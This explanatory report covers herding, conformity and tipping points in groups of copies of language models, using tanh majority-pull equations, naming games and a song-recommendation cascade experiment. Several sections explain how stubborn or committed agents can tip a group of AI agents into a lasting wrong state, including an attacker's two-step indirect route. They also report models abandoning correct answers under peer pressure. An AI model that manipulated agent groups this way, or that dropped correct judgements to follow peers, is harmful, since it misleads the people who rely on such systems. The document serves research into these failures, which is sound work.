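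The second restraint was the regulatory T cells. Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues gave mice a similar antibody in *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (2009). Ordinary T cells responded by releasing IL-2, a cytokine that makes T cells multiply. Regulatory T cells need IL-2 to grow, so its release strengthened the cells that restrain the response. They probably also use IL-2 up, leaving less for the other T cells. IL-2 in the blood reached only about 26 picograms per millilitre, against roughly 4,000 in the volunteers.

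When Gogishvili and colleagues first removed about 95 per cent of the regulatory cells, the same antibody raised IL-2 to 200. IL-6, another cytokine, reached 2,300, compared with 168 in normal mice. The regulatory cells had been protecting the mice. Some cytokines that had surged in the volunteers still stayed low, so removing these cells did not reproduce the whole human reaction.

The reason the brake failed in people is less certain. In 2010 researchers found that the drug also acted on human effector memory T cells, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. These cells remain in the tissues after an infection and release inflammatory cytokines when reactivated. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that safety tests in monkeys did not reveal the danger because the monkeys' effector memory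 cells do not carry CD28. *Living in LALA land* (2024) adds that activation also required the antibody's stem (its Fc region) to attach to other receptors, and that earlier explanations seem to have underestimated this.

It is also unclear whether the storm was a runaway loop or just a very strong effect of the drug. Yiu and colleagues fitted equations to the levels of nine cytokines over five days, allowing each to raise or lower the others. In the fitted model, every disturbance eventually dies out. That would mean the drug caused the surge and the cytokines' effects on each other only reshaped it.

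However, the data can hardly settle the question. Doctors first gave steroids about five and a half hours after the infusion, and cytokines were measured only twice in between, at one and four hours. The model's description of how the storm faded is therefore based on patients whose doctors were suppressing it.

Yiu and colleagues also blamed the drug more than the dose. Their equations are linear, so halving the dose would halve every response, and the equations cannot represent a mechanism that restrains the response at a low dose but fails at a high one. Such a mechanism seems to exist, since Tabares and colleagues reported in 2014 that much smaller doses of the same antibody activated mainly regulatory T cells in volunteers, without a cytokine storm.

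So sameness and strong influence probably both contributed to the harm. The shared CD28 molecule made a vast number of normally different cells respond at once, and their cytokines then spread the response to cells and organs that the drug may not have affected directly.

A two-hour wait after the first dose of the drug would have protected five of the six men, even if nobody understood any of this. The infusions were ten minutes apart, but the first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after a dose, so most of the others had already had their infusions before the first man could have reported one. Staggering the doses could help only if the gap was longer than the delay before symptoms.

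## When does a group of copies tip, and when does it recover?

A group of copies can tip into a lasting bad state if each copy follows the majority strongly and the model's own leaning towards the better option is weak. If that leaning is strong enough, the group recovers without help, even when nearly every copy starts with the worse option. Researchers have measured both tendencies in language models, and a short equation predicts fairly well which groups recover.

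### Fifty copies and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 50 copies of one model. They assigned each copy a starting opinion from an opposing pair, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". Then they repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it a list of the other 49 copies' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copies had no memory, even of their own earlier answers, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political but including cats versus dogs.

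They measured the majority as m, the share of copies holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B. An even split gives m = 0, and m = −1 when every copy holds opinion B.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". When copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, started evenly split, they consistently converged on the first opinion. When 35 of the 50 started with the second (m = −0.4), some runs ended on each side. When 45 started with it (m = −0.8), nearly every run stayed there. But on energy, the same model went back to "renewable energy" from every starting point. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, didn't get stuck even on the first pair.

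De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" when a group settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. For example, a group that would normally favour cats but gets stuck on dogs is misaligned in this sense. This is narrower than the usual meaning of misalignment in AI safety, which is a conflict with human values or intentions. Getting stuck is harmful only if the group's usual choice was better. In the examples below, opinion A is the model's usual choice, and "wrong" means opinion B.

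### The pull of the majority and the model's own leaning

For almost all models and opinion pairs, one formula fitted the probability that a copy chooses opinion A:

P(m) = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1].

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1 as the majority shifts towards A. The number β is how strongly a copy follows the majority. At β = 0 a copy picks at random, and at a very large β it nearly always sides with the majority. The number h is the model's own leaning, on the same scale as m. A leaning of h = 0.1 cancels a majority of m = −0.1, which is a split of 45 to 55 against A.

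Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. When the copies are evenly split, each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. If 45 of 50 copies hold B, that chance drops to 6 per cent, because the majority outweighs the copy's unchanged leaning towards A.

P(m) describes how one copy responds to a list, so a developer could estimate β and h, and thus measure the danger, by showing made-up lists to a single copy, without running a group. Asking the copy for its opinion without a list would not reveal the danger.

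### Where the boundary lies

If every copy answers once, the new majority is on average 2P(m) − 1, which gives

new m = tanh β(m + h).

The group is at rest when the new m equals the old one. The slope of the curve at that point is the loop gain. The slope of tanh x is 1 − tanh² x, and at rest the tanh equals m, so the gain is

β(1 − m²).

With an even split and no leaning, the gain is β. Chance majorities grow if β is above 1, but if it is below 1 they fade and the group never takes a firm side.

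When the copies are close to unanimous, m² is almost 1 and the gain falls well below 1 again, even if β is large. The group is then stable, whether its answer is right or wrong, because a copy that switches sides sees a large majority against it and will probably switch back.

For a small leaning h and β above 1, there are three resting points. One is a large majority for A and another a large majority for B, and both are stable. Between them is an unstable point that acts as a watershed. As h grows, the watershed moves towards the wrong state, until the two meet and vanish. They meet where the gain is exactly 1:

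β(1 − m²) = 1, so |m| = √(1 − 1/β).

At rest, β(m + h) = artanh m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Solving for h and putting in this value of m gives the boundary

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

The group can get stuck in a wrong state if the model's leaning is weaker than this threshold, but it always returns to the model's preferred opinion if the leaning is stronger.

| Pull of the majority, β | Share on the wrong side at the boundary | Leaning needed for recovery, \|h\| |
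|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.54 |

If the copies follow the majority only slightly, the group recovers with almost any leaning. At β = 4, the model's leaning must be strong enough to cancel a majority of 77 to 23.

### Two groups that start 95 per cent wrong

Applying the rule repeatedly shows the difference. Both groups below have β = 2 and start at m = −0.9, with 95 per cent of copies on the wrong side.

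| Round | m with h = 0.1 | m with h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |

The first group becomes slightly more wrong and stays that way. Positive feedback also drives the second group's recovery, which is slow at first and then quick because each copy that returns to A makes the next return more likely.

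The first group could have recovered from a smaller error. Its watershed is at m = −0.20, or 30 wrong copies out of 50. It would usually return to A with clearly fewer than 30 wrong copies and end up at B with clearly more, while near 30 the outcome depends on chance. A group that is already stuck could in principle also recover by chance, but about 18 of its copies would have to switch at nearly the same time, when each has less than a 4 per cent probability of choosing A.

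Just inside the boundary, the gain in the wrong state is only slightly below 1, so small deviations take many rounds to fade. A healthy group close to tipping recovers slowly from small disturbances for the same reason, so slow recovery may serve as a warning.

### How common the danger zone is

The share of opinion pairs inside the boundary was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started ten groups per pair with 95 per cent of the copies wrong. The boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed wrong from those whose groups recovered.

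These shares depend on which opinions the researchers chose, so they don't measure how likely a working group of agents is to get stuck. They also depend on the prompt's wording. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five wordings the researchers tried, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

Larger and more capable models tended to have a higher β, which puts more pairs in the danger zone. Within model families, the difference was pronounced only for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers suggest that more capable models take in the list of opinions more faithfully. If so, groups of more capable models will not necessarily be safer.

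### Taking away the cause is not enough

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which always supported opinion B, and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50 Gemma copies, and it stayed tipped after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents, more than four for every ordinary copy, moved the group only while they were present.

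The first result is an example of hysteresis, in which a group's state depends on its past. To map it, the researchers started with 30 stubborn agents for one opinion, gradually replaced them with 30 for the other, and then reversed the process. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could favor either opinion, depending on which it had favored before. The copies had no memory, so the only record of the past was the list of current opinions, a shared trace like the scent on an ant trail.

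The equation also gives the number of stubborn agents needed. If there are z stubborn agents for each ordinary copy, the ordinary copies make up a smaller part of what each one sees. The gain among them falls to

β(1 − m²) / (1 + z),

and the group tips when this reaches 1. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the tipping point is z = 0.28. In a group of 50 that holds the right opinion, 14 stubborn agents would on average leave 83 per cent of the ordinary copies where they were, while 15 would carry almost all of them to the wrong side. Removing the 15 would then change very little. Bringing the group back would take stubborn agents for the right opinion, but only six of them, since the model's own leaning helps.

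Across models and opinion pairs, the measured tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10 per cent of the group were enough to tip it. An attacker may need even fewer, because copies react to the opinions they see, and one agent that posts ten times as often could look like ten agents.

### Does the rule hold outside this experiment?

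The copies in the experiment had only two options, and each copy saw every other copy's opinion. The researchers also switched the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Most working groups of agents would differ from this setup in at least one of these ways.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) used the same kind of equation to study small debates on more realistic tasks. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano proposed share portfolios, read each other's proposals and revised their own. When the copies' answers were sampled with little randomness, an initial leaning towards US shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns were worse. With more randomness, the group resisted the bias better. In such small groups, the change between these outcomes was gradual, with no sharp threshold.

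In Okawa's debates, the group exaggerated a leaning that its members already had. The tanh rule also predicts this. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a copy facing an even split chooses A 60 per cent of the time, but a group that starts evenly split normally ends up with about 99 per cent choosing A. A group whose members lean towards a bad option can therefore go wrong without any outside push.

Other evidence suggests that copies sometimes agree without influencing each other much. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), De Nobili put copies of three small models on a grid, where each saw only its four neighbours' answers and replied yes or no. Most of the agreement came from a shared leaning towards one answer. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness, the fitted values imply that a copy would answer yes about 94 per cent of the time even if all four neighbours had answered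 no. Agreement of this kind is a correlated failure with little or no feedback loop. However, much of the leaning may come from using "yes" and "no" as the options. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", and used meaningless letters instead to avoid this. De Nobili's finding also fits the tanh rule, in which a strong leaning keeps a group from getting stuck on the opposite answer.

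The findings about reasoning are in conflict. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that telling models to think step by step halved their conformity to a unanimous group, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), a unanimous wrong group made 23 open models abandon 22.8 per cent of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer, reasoning was the only remedy that made them better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting correct ones.

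However, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the correlation between the answers of five copies of a reasoning model rose from about 0.91 to 0.98 after a debate. For a model without reasoning, it fell from about 0.96 to 0.91. Some of the reasoning model's convergence may be harmless agreement on correct answers, since it got 87 per cent of the questions right on its own and the other model got only 56 per cent. Reasoning probably lowers β where a copy can check the answer for itself. There is less reason to expect it to help with matters of opinion, which a copy can't check.

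### Are larger groups more likely to tip?

In their 2024 experiments, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that the pull of the majority, β, usually weakened as the group grew. But larger groups need a stronger pull to become unanimous in a reasonable time. A group of N copies needs a β of roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000. Groups therefore stopped reaching full agreement above about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, all of which are now old models.

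The 2026 experiments by De Marzo's group gave the opposite result. In three newer models, β stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 to 500, and the leaning h tended to shrink. A higher β and a smaller h both make it easier for a group to get stuck. The two studies used different models and different kinds of options, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast.

Agreement can still fail when there are more than two options. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a common number, with no reason to prefer one number over another. The groups often failed, and larger groups failed more often. Most failures were stalls and timeouts. A group that stalls is of little use, but it isn't locked into a wrong answer.

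### A bias that first appears in the third round

In the experiments so far, copies saw several others at once, but in a naming game they meet in pairs. Each picks a word from a list, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each copy sees only a record of its own last few meetings, and the prompt does not mention a wider group. Nobody rewards the group as a whole for agreeing.

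In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies play this game with ten letters as the words. With all four models they tested, each group settled on a single letter. Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference among them at the start.

A simpler game with only the letters Q and M shows where such a bias can come from. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting, 48.7 per cent in their second and 56.3 per cent in their third. Neither of the first two figures differs clearly from a coin toss. Copies nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after one mismatch, but after two mismatches they treated the letters differently. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M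 chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The two figures would have been equal if the copies had no preference between the letters.

So each copy already had the bias, but only in its response to certain histories, which a test that starts with an empty context can't detect. Once M has a small lead, copies meet it and succeed with it more often, which strengthens the lead.

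Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they have read about such games. When they showed the prompt to a range of models, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models described a game for two players, and that a large group would not reach agreement if each pair stuck to its first successful word. They add that recognising the game does not explain why M should beat Q. The objection matters more for using models as stand-ins for people than for the safety of groups of copies, because a group that locks in by following its training data is just as stuck.

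### From two copies to a million

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same game to study the effect of group size. Running very large groups of real models would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five meetings, there are only 1,365 histories. They then simulated groups whose members chose words with the recorded probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched those of groups of real models. The simulated groups ranged from two copies to a million, according to Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London.

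The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of socially loaded words. A group could amplify a preference that single copies already had, develop one where they had none, or reverse one. For example, single copies of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Copies of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi copies settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies on "his".

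Flint and colleagues also call this misalignment, by which they mean only a mismatch between what single copies prefer and what the group settles on. They say explicitly that this differs from a conflict with human values. Their definition also differs slightly from the one in the 50-copy experiments, which compared a group with the same group starting from an even split.

As groups grew, chance mattered less. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", 60 per cent of runs ended on "African" with 3 copies, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000. A simple majority vote behaves similarly. If each voter independently has a 56 per cent chance of choosing A, then A wins 59 per cent of votes among 3 voters, 89 per cent among 101 and more than 99.9 per cent among 1,001. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in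 a large one, so even a slight bias in how copies respond decides the outcome there.

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 copies for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". For two word pairs, large groups of Llama copies never settled. A developer who tests groups of ten copies could therefore see a mixture of good and bad outcomes and attribute the bad ones to chance, even though a group of a thousand would end up in the bad state every time.

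### Tipping a group in two steps

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn a convention that a group had already settled on, by adding committed agents that always used the other word. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 67 per cent of the group for Llama 2 70B down to 2 per cent (one agent in 48) for Llama 3 70B. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent.

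Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, mapped these thresholds for every pair among eight words for emotions. The threshold often differed greatly depending on the direction of the change. In groups of copies of a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of committed agents could move the group from "sadness" to "joy", but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. The group moved from "trust" to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no number of them could bring it back. A group's stability therefore depends on which alternative the committed agents push.

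An attacker can exploit this by first moving the group to a third word from which the target is easier to reach. If the same committed agents carry out both steps, the attacker needs only enough of them for the harder step. Such detours can allow transitions that would otherwise need a majority or be impossible, but useful ones are uncommon. With one word in between, fewer than 10 per cent of routes needed a smaller total share of committed agents than the direct route. These routes kept passing through the same few words, so a defender who knew the words could watch for them.

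Sometimes the group doesn't have to settle on the word in between. In one case with Qwen copies, moving the group straight from "sadness" to "fear" required 17 per cent of the agents to be committed. When the committed agents briefly promoted "surprise" first, 14 per cent was enough, but when they promoted it for too long, the group settled on "surprise" instead.

These were homogeneous groups of fairly small models choosing among words of equal value, so the particular thresholds are weak evidence about agents doing real work. But the same method could help a group recover. If moving the group directly from a bad state to a good one takes too many agents, Flint and colleagues suggest steering it through an intermediate state, though it could get stuck there.

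## Do copies of a model follow one another's choices?

Copies of a model follow one another's choices when they can see them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 168,480 agents and found that most models did this more than people had in a similar experiment. A few early choices often determined what the whole group would favour. Economists showed in 1992 that rational people can have good reason to ignore their own evidence and follow others, but that a whole group can go wrong when they do.

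### Why the third chooser ignores its own evidence

An information cascade starts when someone's best choice is to do what earlier choosers did, regardless of their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) used the idea to explain why people in one place behave alike and why their behaviour can change suddenly.

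Suppose several agents choose, one after another, between two repairs for a bug. Only one repair works, and at the start each is equally likely to be that one. Each agent runs a private test that points to the right repair two times in three. Each agent can also see which repairs earlier agents chose, but not their test results.

The first agent follows its own test. The second agent makes the same choice if its test agrees with the first agent's choice. If its test disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume it follows its own test. So each of the first two choices reveals that agent's test result.

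Now suppose that both chose A and the third agent's test points to B. A result for A doubles the odds in favour of A, and a result for B halves them, so the odds are

2 × 2 × ½ = 2,

or two to one for A. The third agent does best to choose A against its own test. It would also have chosen A if its test had pointed to A, so its choice tells the fourth agent nothing. The fourth agent therefore faces the same decision as the third, and everyone from then on chooses A.

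If the first two agents disagree, their results cancel out and the third starts afresh. The first two are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong repair. Each follower is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an agent that relies on its own test, so following makes sense for each agent. But if 101 agents relied on their own tests and then voted, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that this kind of waste generally results when people sensibly do what others do.

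A cascade among rational agents is also fragile. After a hundred choices for A, the group has still used only two test results. If someone then publishes a result that points to B, the next agent whose own test points to B has two results on each side and can trust its own test again. Agents that counted every earlier choice as separate evidence would be much harder to persuade, because they would treat a hundred choices for A as a hundred test results.

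### Models as choosers

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a version of this problem. In a medical task, the model saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, and each source alone was right two times in three. When the combined evidence favoured one diagnosis by two to one, as it does for the third agent above, the models chose that diagnosis 94 per cent of the time.

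The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave each piece of evidence, where 1 means the evidence was weighted at its true strength. In the medical task, the models gave their own evidence a weight of 0.57 and a colleague's opinion 0.66. In a legal task, where each source was right only 55 per cent of the time, they gave their own evidence 0.81 and other people's about 1.55, nearly twice as much. In an investment task, where each source was right 70 per cent of the time, the models gave their own evidence more weight than other people's. It made no difference whether the other advisers were humans or AIs.

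This suggests that models herd most when their own evidence is weakest. However, each level of reliability came with a different story, so something about legal cases could also explain the result. The colleagues were also fictional, so no model's choice could affect a later one. Testing for a feedback loop requires showing models the real choices that earlier models made.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

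The best-known test of this kind, the Music Lab, used people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In each of two experiments, the researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds". Download counts started at zero in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own.

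The same songs fared differently across the eight worlds, so their success didn't depend only on quality. The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

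Hashemi's team repeated the design with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs with Suno, an AI music program, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents saw only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music.

Each agent chose four of the 48 titles, read the lyrics of those songs, and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model, 1,440 of the 12,960 agents did this without seeing how many recommendations the songs had received, which gave an independent baseline. The other agents were split into 16 worlds of 720, where they saw every song's recommendation count so far. In eight of these worlds, the titles were in random order. In the other eight, the most recommended songs came first, and agents were told this in the prompt.

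### Two measures of herding

The researchers used two main measures. Both start from a song's market share, which is its share of all the recommendations in its world. The first, divergence, compares a world that showed counts with the independent baseline:

D = Σ p log(p / q).

Here p is a song's share in the world with counts, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all the songs. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two of the eight worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

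An example with two songs shows why both measures are useful. Suppose each song gets half the recommendations when agents choose independently. If two worlds with counts both end at 90 to 10 in favour of the first song, the divergence is 0.37 in each and the unpredictability is zero. The counts have pushed the group the same way both times, perhaps by amplifying a leaning the copies already shared. If one world ends at 90 to 10 and the other at 10 to 90, the divergence is still 0.37 in each, but the unpredictability is 0.8, because chance differences at the start grew and determined which song won.

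### What the counts did

Showing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its baseline. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human figure when the titles were in random order and four times when the list was sorted. But models varied widely. With a sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

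Unpredictability also rose, averaging 0.0239 across the models with a sorted list, compared with 0.0028 when agents chose independently. These numbers are small only because the shares are spread over 48 songs. About 57 per cent of the recommendations in one sorted world would have to move to different songs to match another, compared with 7 per cent for two groups of independent agents.

The first 30 agents strongly influenced the result. The table gives correlations for the worlds with sorted lists. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

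| Who chose | Final shares and independent baseline | First 30 choosers and everyone later |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the other 690 agents almost exactly reproduced the ranking that the first 30 had happened to set, much as ants keep favoring a branch that got an early lead. With GPT-5, the two correlations are close to each other, partly because the early agents' choices already resembled those of independent agents.

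Lowering the temperature makes sampling less random, but when Hashemi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.7 in the eight models without reasoning, the average divergence rose slightly. Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent can recommend only a song it has picked from the list of titles, so when it can read only a few, the counts have more influence on which songs it considers.

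### People corrected themselves, and models mostly didn't

A cascade can correct itself if later choosers give the songs enough attention. To test this, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs were in random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the most popular came first.

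Among the models, some worlds moved closer to the baseline and others moved away. With sorted lists, the average change was near zero, which is more worrying for some models than for others. GPT-5's recommendations were already close to its baseline, so there was little to correct, but Gemma 3 4B's had moved far from its baseline and stayed there. The worlds ended after 720 agents, and a longer run might have shown some recovery.

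### How far the comparison with people goes

The human and model experiments differed in several ways, and Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark. People listened to music, while the agents read lyrics. People downloaded songs for themselves and could sample as many as they liked, while agents recommended songs to others and had to sample exactly four. When the songs were in random order, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. The agents' tastes came from assigned personas, which may vary less than real people's tastes. Nobody has yet run the new version with people, so the different tasks could explain part of the gap.

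People probably look more prone to herding than they are, because they tend to choose songs near the top of the list. They did this even when the list was in random order, while most models chose fairly evenly from the whole list. When the most popular songs are listed first, people will tend to choose them even if they ignore the counts. The researchers suggest listing the least popular songs first, which would separate the effect of position from the effect of popularity.

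There is also no correct song to recommend. If the goal is to recommend a song others will like, an agent has some reason to consult the counts, so diverging from the baseline isn't necessarily an error. But responding to counts in the same way could do harm when agents rank job applicants or review research papers.

The comparisons between models are more reliable because all 13 had the same songs and instructions. The finding that showing the counts creates a loop is also fairly reliable, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

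### Does it matter that the others are copies?

Agents in the song experiment weren't told that the earlier recommendations came from copies of the same model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether such information matters by showing 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.4 per cent when they were labelled as members of the model's own family, and 6.9 per cent when they were labelled as GPT models.

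Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own model family, but the rise was not statistically significant. Dividing the models into meaningless blue and green groups had at least as much effect, with a conformity rate of 16.4 per cent for their own colour and 4.2 per cent for the other. So the models seem to respond to group labels in general, rather than having any special trust in copies of themselves.

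A lone dissenter may also reduce conformity less in models than in people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, one dissenter who gave the correct answer cut people's conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* found that, on general-knowledge questions, one dissenter moderately reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned, from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent.

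### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general index of capability diverged less from their baselines. With sorted lists, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85. The eight models without reasoning diverged 3.2 times as far on average as the five with it. But in the 50-copy experiments on pairs of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models tend to follow the majority more closely. The two experiments differed in several ways that could affect the result.

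| | Opinion experiment | Song experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Two opinions | 48 songs |
| What a copy sees of the others | A list of 49 individual opinions | A running count for each song |
| What it can judge for itself | Only the names of the opinions | Titles and lyrics |
| Persona | None | Age, gender, country and musical taste |
| Reasoning | Off or minimal | On for five of 13 models |
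| What the researchers compare | The pull of the majority, β | Distance from the model's own baseline |

The last row may explain much of the conflict. Under the tanh rule, a model's own preference can outweigh even a strong pull if it is firm enough. A more capable model could therefore follow majorities more closely and still stray less, if it also had firmer preferences. The song experiment shows some sign of this, since the reasoning models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs even when they chose independently.

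Another possible reason, which De Marzo and colleagues suggested, is that capable models read a long list of opinions more accurately. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examined the 2024 experiments, in which the two options were neutral and a copy had only the majority to guide it. It found that the model could detect a majority of 75 to 25 at every group size, but that narrow majorities became harder to detect as the list grew. On this account, better counting partly explains why capable models seem to have a stronger tendency to conform. However, De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks in 2024, so the question remains open. In the song experiment, every model received the totals as numbers, so counting well gave no advantage.

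The two studies' results don't conflict for the models they both tested, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B without reasoning. In the opinion experiment, the 27B model had the stronger pull towards the majority. In the song experiment, it also strayed further from its baseline, with a correlation of 0.18 between its sorted worlds and its baseline, compared with 0.43 for the 12B model.

That makes reasoning a plausible source of the difference, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3.1, run without reasoning, have nearly the same capability score, and R1 stayed much closer to its baseline (0.63 against 0.32). But GPT-5 nano, which also reasons, did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't make a model ignore the songs' popularity, which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in every one of its reasoning logs.

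A model's size alone is a poor predictor of how often it follows a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the small Llama 3.2 3B adopted the unlabelled majority's wrong answer 40.8 per cent of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. But in *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B conformed to a majority 39 per cent of the time and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B only 8 per cent, although the two models were given different sets of questions.

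Task difficulty has a more consistent effect. In *Conformity Mitigations*, models facing a wrong majority with one dissenter abandoned 15 per cent of their correct answers on general knowledge, 46 per cent on hard science questions and 55 per cent on obscure facts. A more capable model finds fewer questions hard, so it should herd less on any given task, but that advantage could disappear if developers then give it harder tasks. Hashemi and colleagues similarly expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that it may increase if tasks get harder and agents also put pressure on each other or gain from agreeing.

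To settle the question, researchers could run the same models on both tasks, with reasoning switched on and off, and show the others' choices sometimes as a list and sometimes as totals. They might not need whole groups for this, as with the tanh rule. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. A single agent's responses were enough to predict how far a post would spread through a full network, but only if the measurements accounted for how many contacts the agent had.

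If capable models no longer followed the majority more than weaker models did once they were given the totals, better counting would explain the opinion results. Reasoning would explain the song results if capable models herded less only with reasoning switched on. The likeliest explanation seems to be that capable models follow the majority closely when they have nothing else to go on, but rely more on their own judgement when they can evaluate the options. This fits both experiments and the effect of difficulty, but nobody has tested it directly.

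## What goes wrong when copies share one computer system?

Copies that share a computer system often try to do the same thing at the same time. They can overload a server, flood a queue with requests or overwrite each other's work, even if no copy can see what the others are choosing. Often this is only a correlated failure, but it becomes a feedback loop if the copies respond in ways that make the problem worse.

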